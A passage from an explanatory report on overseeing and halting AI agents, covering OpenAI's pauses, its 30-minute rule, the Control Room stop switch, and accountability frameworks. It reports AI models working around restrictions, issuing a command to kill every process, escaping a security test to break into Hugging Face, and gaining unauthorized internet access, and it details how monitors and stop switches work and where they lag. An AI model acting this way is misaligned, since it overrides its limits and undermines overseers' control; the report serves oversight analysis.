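The formula gives the wrong answer if C leaves out damage that the halt itself causes. If the retailer uses an agent to move gift card balances to a new system, and the agent closes each old card before opening a new one, a halt between the two steps leaves a customer with no card. If sorting out such cases would cost $50,000, the threshold rises from 0.2 percent to 5.2 percent. The person who can halt the agent may not know that any transfers are under way.

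Engineers can make stopping an agent mid-transfer less disruptive by having it complete or reverse the transfer first. Staff would still need a second control that cuts the agent off immediately, because a faulty agent may fail to carry out an orderly stop.

An agent can also do harm by stopping other processes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found several stuck processes and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that part of the system. The command timed out before it took effect.

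H includes only harm that has not happened yet, so a halt prevents far more harm if the agent's messages are still being held for their two-hour delay.

### OpenAI's pauses and its 30-minute rule

The model that issued the kill command could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had given some of its staff limited access to it. After the model repeatedly worked around restrictions, OpenAI paused that access, added safeguards and then restored part of it. One safeguard was a monitor that examines the whole session, because steps that look acceptable individually can form an unacceptable sequence. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume it after a false alarm. In a replay of a small set of earlier incidents, the safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

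This lets software stop the agent and the user release it. The user knows what the agent was supposed to do, but also wants the work finished. Most paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so a user's consent is weak protection against a serious fault. A second person's consent would be more reassuring after a serious alarm.

A more serious failure came in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company responded by stopping research runs of its most advanced models if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each kind of work individually before letting it resume. Restarting everything at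 once would have been faster, but it would have relied on one repair suiting every case.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. An unreleased model, Astra, had come close enough to OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk that the company treated it as critical, which committed it to pausing development under its own policy.

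The August document also contains a rule for halting individual runs. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

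The rule rightly does not require the teams to show that the danger is real or estimate its probability. But it allows them 30 minutes, and OpenAI's target for issuing an alert after its monitoring detects troubling activity is another 30, so a dangerous run could continue for an hour without anyone missing a target. The earlier calculation supports such a delay only for agents that do little damage per minute, which is hard to assume of an agent that may already have crossed a critical security boundary. The rule also gives the duty to three teams, and unless one person on call has to act, each team may leave the decision to the others, which Sagan called social shirking.

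### The alert of September 20

On September 20, an OpenAI research agent gained limited internet access without authorization. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went out about 12 minutes after the agent first contacted an outside service. A staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

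Detection therefore worked reasonably well. The run continued past the first few minutes because the automatic stop failed, but people who knew about the alert could still have ended it. If the 30-minute rule applied, as it presumably should to an unauthorized internet connection, they were about two hours late. Staff may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, or they may have lacked a quick way to end that particular run. Either explanation would fit the changes OpenAI made afterward, but neither is established.

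The incident is also a reason to test automatic stops regularly, as organizations test fire alarms. Two days earlier, California's governor signed an order that, Stan reports, directs state officials to promote a shutdown switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and using tools with its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the August improvements had been insufficient. Before resuming, the company required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack its own system again to look for others. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the model involved would not resume training, and that OpenAI planned a new training run with further work on the model's behavior.

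The pause ended on October 1. Announcing the conditions in advance made it harder for OpenAI to lower them as the delay grew more expensive, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them.

### A central switch

In November OpenAI described a system that gives its staff and monitors one place from which to stop research runs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives its speed as 35 seconds from the decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

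1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model under observation. Depending on the risk, it raises an alarm or pauses the job itself.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has withdrawn permission, the software refuses the request, and the agent can't plan another step.

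The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores permissions instead of checking them each time, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate. The main improvement is that the stop takes place outside researchers' own programs, so an individual researcher can no longer leave it out by mistake. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, notes that the halt does not depend on whether researchers built a stop function into those programs.

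The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, not from the first sign of trouble. The table applies this delay to the September 20 alert, but only the first row describes what happened.

| Minutes after the agent's first outside contact | Alert | Order to stop | Output ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 20 | 12 | About 162, by hand | About 162 |
| Teams use their full 30 minutes | 12 | 42 | Before 43 |
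| First person to respond orders a halt at once | 12 | 15 | Before 16 |
| Monitor orders the halt itself | 12 | 12 | Before 13 |

Control Room would have saved almost nothing if staff had still taken two and a half hours to act. It helps most if the monitor can halt an agent on its own, or if the first person to respond can do so without waiting for other teams. OpenAI now uses automatic halts in one important case. When monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, it pages security staff and stops the job, 日本時事新聞 reports. Most of the remaining delay then comes from detection.

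Refusing the model's next request also may not undo its last one. A program the agent started a minute earlier could keep copying files after the agent has stopped. An organization that builds a similar switch should also be able to revoke the agent's credentials and end the programs it launched.

Control Room fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until it is working again. This prevents an agent from escaping control by disabling Control Room, but it also means a single fault there can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. OpenAI can accept that risk because a delayed experiment rarely harms anyone, but a hospital whose agents order blood tests would need a different arrangement.

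### Who may let the work continue

At OpenAI, authority over releases sits higher in the organization. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on November 18, treats research, employee use and customer use as separate stages. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

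Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards for deployment, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. In Weill's terms, the group has an input right and the leaders have the decision right. Hopkins would probably approve of letting experts take their objections to the top, but approve less of letting the people responsible for revenue overrule them, with only a board committee above both.

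OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for a written justification whenever the company accepts a model's remaining risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This practice would be useful at any company because the people watching an agent would know what should make them stop it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, goes further and proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Continuing a run would then require a justification, whereas under the August rule a run continued until something raised an alarm. OpenAI describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation, as an aspiration.

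### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that Anthropic walked back the pledge, arguing that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals race ahead.

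According to that argument, one drawback of halting is that a rival makes progress in the meantime, and this drawback grows with the length of the pause. The argument has some force against stopping development for six months but almost none against halting one suspicious run for an hour, so a company could accept it in full and still let every engineer stop a run. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic took the position that its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

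Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) remains a voluntary framework as of its July 8 version. An April revision strengthened outside scrutiny through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's board. According to Anthropic's summary of the change, the trust may request external reviews of the company's risk reports, approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers could influence whether Anthropic releases a model or continues to offer it, but a review takes weeks, so they would not help anyone stop a dangerous agent run the same night.

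Google DeepMind's main check also comes before release. Its framework, as quoted by Winsome Marketing, calls for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached certain critical capability levels. The review must show how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. Like Anthropic's external reviews, this is a slow and deliberate check on a large decision. OpenAI's paging rule instead specifies when particular teams must halt a job that is already running. Both AI developers and companies that only use agents need both kinds of rule.

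### Research runs and customers' agents

OpenAI gives three reasons for controlling research more strictly than released products, according to 日本時事新聞. Research models have not completed the safety training and reviews that come before release. Researchers sometimes use much larger groups of agents, such as the 10,000 that worked together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

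These conditions favor a central switch that anyone responsible can use freely. OpenAI owns the computers, its research runs have no customers, and staff can usually repeat an interrupted experiment. C is mostly lost computing time and delay. These losses can be large for a company racing its competitors, but they rarely injure anybody.

OpenAI's employees use a new model after the research stage and before its public release. At this stage the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so OpenAI relies less on containment and more on monitoring and the model's own behavior. By default, employees who use OpenAI's coding agent must also use a tool that flags risky actions and sends them to the user for a decision. This stage is the most similar to how an ordinary company uses agents, which are useful there because they can reach real systems.

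Stopping a model is more complicated once customers depend on it. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's customer-facing services run outside Control Room and have their own means of withdrawing a model and handling emergencies. Stan cites experts who doubt that one switch could stop a large model, because it runs in many data centers so that it can survive the failure of any one, and the developer may not control them all. Withdrawing a model also stops the work of customers who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI therefore relies partly on investigating suspicious accounts afterward, when it can compare evidence across several of them.

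The retailer has no access to its vendor's switch but doesn't need it to stop its own agents. The clothing team can halt the clothing agent, and the oversight office can withdraw all five agents' credentials. But the vendor can also halt the model for reasons unrelated to the retailer, which would stop all five agents at once, perhaps halfway through a transfer of gift card balances. The retailer should rehearse this case as well as its own halts. It needs a way to find unfinished transactions and a person who can send food warnings by hand.

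## Who answers when an agent does harm?

Once staff have stopped a harmful agent and dealt with its unfinished work, someone still has to explain what happened, compensate the people it hurt and fix the cause. Divided oversight can make this difficult because a vendor, a platform team, a manager and a reviewer may each have made a decision that looked reasonable but contributed to the harm. The company may then find nobody to hold responsible, or it may blame whoever was closest to the agent when it acted.

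### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible. Thompson rejected blaming the person at the top for everything, since that person may have known or controlled very little. He also rejected blaming only the organization as a whole, because then no individual has to explain anything.

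Thompson preferred to judge each person separately. People are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their actions or omissions helped cause it, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Several people can meet this test for the same outcome.

Suppose the grocery agent sends its peanut coupon to a nut-free household, and a child there has an allergic reaction. Investigators trace the message to four decisions.

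| Who | What they decided | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Released a faster version of its model that more often overlooks details late in a long document | Its tests had shown the decline, and its release notes mentioned it | Delay the update or warn customers more clearly |
| Platform team at headquarters | Installed the update for all five agents on the same day | It had read the notes, but not that dietary requests come last in grocery records | Test the update on one agent first |
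| Head of grocery marketing | Gave one reviewer an hour a day to check 300 offers | The reviewer had complained about the pace | Send fewer offers or pay for more reviewing time |
| Reviewer | Approved the offer after 12 seconds | The approval screen did not show the dietary request | Open the customer's full record |

The head of grocery marketing is the most responsible by Thompson's test, having known about the problem and been able to reduce it. The platform team can plead ignorance, but it could have learned where the dietary requests were by asking the grocery team. The vendor knew about the decline but didn't know what its customers kept at the end of their records. The reviewer made the last decision before the harm but had the least knowledge and the least choice, because no one could have opened every full record in an hour.

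The retailer's oversight office made no decision about this message, but it bears some responsibility because its minimum rules did not require anyone to test a vendor's update before installing it.

### Blame for the nearest operator

The approval log contains only the reviewer's name, so a hurried investigation may stop with the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, a human operator absorbs the blame, even if the operator barely controlled it, and this protects the system and the organizations behind it.

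One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators had to rely on a misleading valve light. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had had little chance to practice because of automation, and they stalled the aircraft.

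The pilots did make serious mistakes, and Elish's argument is consistent with that. But if an investigation stops at the operator's mistake, the conditions that made it likely remain. If the retailer dismisses the reviewer, the replacement will still have 12 seconds per offer and a screen that omits dietary requests. The retailer may have added a human reviewer so that someone would be accountable, but under these conditions the reviewer may only take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

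### Duties without the means to carry them out

Critics of federated oversight say it fragments accountability, because headquarters can pass duties to the units and then disclaim the results. BP, for example, gave its refinery managers wide discretion without making its expectations clear. But delegation fragments accountability only if the unit lacks the means to do what headquarters expects.

The head of grocery marketing could lack the means to prevent harm for several reasons. The platform team installs updates without asking, so the head answers for the agent's behavior but has no authority to postpone a change to it. The vendor sends its release notes only to the platform team, so the head lacks the information to object. The grocery line would also have to pay for a second reviewer from its own budget, while headquarters would pay any damages.

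If the retailer corrected all this, it could fairly hold the head of grocery marketing responsible for the coupon. Federation would then make accountability clearer, because one person would know the customers, control the reviewer's workload and be able to refuse a bad update. If the retailer wants every agent to run the same version of the model, it can control updates from headquarters, but then the platform team has to answer for them. The office also has to answer for harm that no single unit can see, such as five messages to the same customer in one day.

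The retailer can check this before anything goes wrong. It could ask each person assigned a duty to demonstrate it by halting the agent, retrieving yesterday's records or rejecting a trial update. If someone cannot do so, the organization chart assigns them a duty they are unable to carry out.

### When central approval becomes paperwork

Centralized oversight makes one office responsible, but it can still leave unclear who answers for harm. Suppose the office approved the grocery agent in January based on a 40-page application, and the platform team installed the vendor's update in June. After the allergic reaction, the grocery team says that the office approved the agent. The office replies that, according to the application, a person would check every offer. Both are telling the truth, but the application the office approved no longer describes the agent accurately.

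Central approval can also make the grocery team less careful, because checking the agent now looks like the office's job. This is an example of what Sagan calls social shirking, here between a unit and headquarters. Reviewers may also concentrate on completing the application. Webb thought the team that approved the trailers at Texas City had done this. How often this happens with agents is unknown, and a conscientious office might well keep its units alert.

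The office could make its approval lapse whenever the model, the tools or the reviewer's workload changes. The head of grocery marketing would then have to confirm that the description was still accurate. This confirmation could also become a formality, so the office would need to compare some descriptions with what the agents actually do.

### The governance inversion hypothesis

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, makes the broader argument that adding governance can itself reduce an organization's control over AI. As regulators demand more, companies create committees, policies and reporting systems. Frimpong expects control to decline in four ways:

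1. Authority fragments. Legal, compliance, security, audit and technology staff all acquire a role, and it becomes unclear who can make a decision.
2. Governance becomes symbolic. A company creates an ethics committee that reassures outsiders but cannot veto a deployment.
3. Control moves outside. The company remains accountable for the system, while vendors control the model and its updates.
4. Authority is paralyzed. People who fear liability, or are unsure of their powers, wait for one another during an emergency.

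Sociologists have long argued that organizations adopt formal structures to look legitimate while their work continues much as before. In that account, a committee without power mostly wastes money. Frimpong makes the stronger claim that such a committee does harm by dispersing authority somebody previously held.

The paper proposes a hypothesis but provides no evidence that this happens. Frimpong describes the work as conceptual, calls its six propositions exploratory and does not claim that inversion occurs in every organization. The paper cites an earlier study by Frimpong and Botchey, which found that many AI governance roles were advisory and poorly resourced. That finding would show that the roles are weak, but not that regulation weakened them.

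Part of the hypothesis is also nearly true by definition. One proposition predicts inversion in organizations that expand formal governance without concentrating authority. Its signs of inversion include low concentration of authority and an inability to override AI decisions, so the supposed cause and effect overlap. Growing dependence on vendors has a simpler explanation than regulation, since few companies can build their own advanced models.

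Researchers could test the claim by timing how long companies take to halt a test agent before and after a new rule. Suppose the average rises from 20 minutes to 30 in companies the rule covers, and from 20 to 28 in similar companies it does not. The rule would then account for about two of the ten extra minutes, and something else, such as more complicated agents, would account for the other eight.

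Frimpong's practical advice does not depend on the hypothesis. The advice is to give governance staff the power to pause a deployment, direct access to technical information and contractual rights to audit vendors. Frimpong also recommends concentrating veto authority, which a company could do in a central function or equally in the head of each unit, as long as everyone knew who that was.

### The three lines model

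Banks and many other large companies already divide such duties using the three lines model, also called three lines of defense. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, publishes the best-known version. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes a version for AI companies. The last column of the table applies the model to the retailer.

| Line | Duty | At an AI company | At the retailer |
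|---|---|---|---|
| First | Provides the product and manages its risks | Research leads and product managers, up to the executive in charge of research or products | The five product lines |
| Second | Advises the first line, monitors it and challenges it | Risk management, legal and compliance teams | The oversight office |
| Third | Checks both other lines and reports to the board | Internal audit | An internal auditor |

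The model addresses the problem of many hands by making the people who run a system responsible for its risks, however much advice they receive. Schuett also advises against dividing final responsibility between executives. The auditors give the board information that does not depend on management. Outside directors need this because they work part time and otherwise rely on what executives tell them.

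Schuett would generally not give second-line duties to an AI company's technical safety or ethics teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. These teams may know the most about a danger but have no formal duty to challenge the managers who accept it.

The three lines model fits federated oversight more easily than centralized oversight. If the retailer's office approves, watches and stops every agent, it does much of the first line's work, and only the auditor can independently challenge it. The same conflict arises under federation if the office runs the shared platform and installs its updates. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) suggests that audit committees should examine whether the three lines actually work.

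The model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 in banking, where it also attracted criticism. Schuett summarizes a paper by Arndorfer and Minto that identified several past failures. Banks rewarded the first line more for profits than for reducing risk. Risk staff in the second line were too close to the people they monitored and often lacked the skill to challenge them. The quality of internal audit depended on the individual auditors. Arndorfer and Minto wanted to add bank supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line.

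Schuett also cites other critics, who say that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. They add that the model creates a false sense of security, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is." The model can therefore reproduce the problem of many hands, which it was meant to solve.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75 percent said their organizations used the model, but the figure excludes people who had not heard of it. The most relevant study covered 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units, but the study measured only perceptions and covered only internal audit. Schuett also found no sign in 2022 that leading AI companies had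 adopted the model.

### What the law requires of deployers

Courts and regulators usually look first to the organization rather than to any of its departments. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay compensation. That chatbot only gave information, but a company would presumably find it no easier to deny responsibility for an agent that sends offers in its name.

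Under the European Union's AI Act, an organization that uses an AI system under its own authority is a deployer. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." A deployer would probably not meet this requirement by assigning oversight to a reviewer who has 12 seconds per decision and cannot stop the system.

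Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. For most companies, violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

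Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own resources for human oversight. A company could therefore comply by assigning oversight either to a central office or to people in each unit, provided that the overseers have the competence, authority and support the Act requires.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. A deployer needs to check the Act's current text to know whether the duties apply yet.

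The retailer's marketing agents would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's list covers areas such as employment, credit, education and law enforcement, not ordinary discounts. An agent that ranked job applicants would normally be covered. EU data protection law has applied since 2018 to any company that decides why and how to use the personal data of people in the EU, and it requires the company to be able to demonstrate compliance. Even though Article 26 did not apply, the retailer would have to explain why its agent ignored a dietary request if it sells in the EU.

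### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators can check a company without depending on its management, but Schuett notes that they may lack context and that companies may be reluctant to show them sensitive work. Evaluators therefore need people inside the company who can explain what they are seeing. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI was partly about how freely such insiders may speak.

On October 1, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Its spokesperson told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information outside established procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

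A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak worked on the Hugging Face investigation while its policies were still developing, and tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni was working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI models. According to the letter, Balesni checked with managers, removed sensitive details before sharing material and understood that senior people supported the work.

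*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, which concerned access to an executive's email. Wang says that the company had granted the access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when asked. According to the letter, Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. On this account, the dismissal had no direct connection with outside evaluators, although Wang believes that working closely with such groups put employees at risk.

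Korbak says OpenAI gave a reason only orally, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak replies that "talking to METR" was the job. OpenAI denies that the firings were retaliation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as calling the matter a "breach of trust" and saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR.

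The Wall Street Journal reported more details on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the outside safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings. Disappearing messages make it harder for a company to establish what its employees shared, but they do not show that anyone shared confidential information, and the researchers deny doing so.

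Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Their letter of October 29 requested answers by November 13, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

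The public record does not show whose account is right. Employees can do valuable safety work and still break a legitimate rule on confidential information, and a company can use a real violation as a pretext for firing them. OpenAI has an interest in protecting its secrets, some of which could help attackers. But it has not described the conduct in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether dismissal was proportionate, and its remaining researchers cannot easily tell what the rule was.

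The letter asks OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A usable rule would cover which information they may share, through which channels, and who quickly decides whether to share more when an evaluator asks. It would also have to protect employees who embarrass the company while following the rule. METR's own work illustrates why evaluators need such contacts. EconoTimes reports that METR found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during a summer pilot. OpenAI later said that it had fixed those affecting live systems, but METR had not evaluated that claim.

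The retailer would need a similar rule for a much smaller audit. If an outside auditor asks why the grocery agent sent the peanut coupon, the reviewer should not need permission from the head of grocery marketing to answer that the job allowed 12 seconds per offer.
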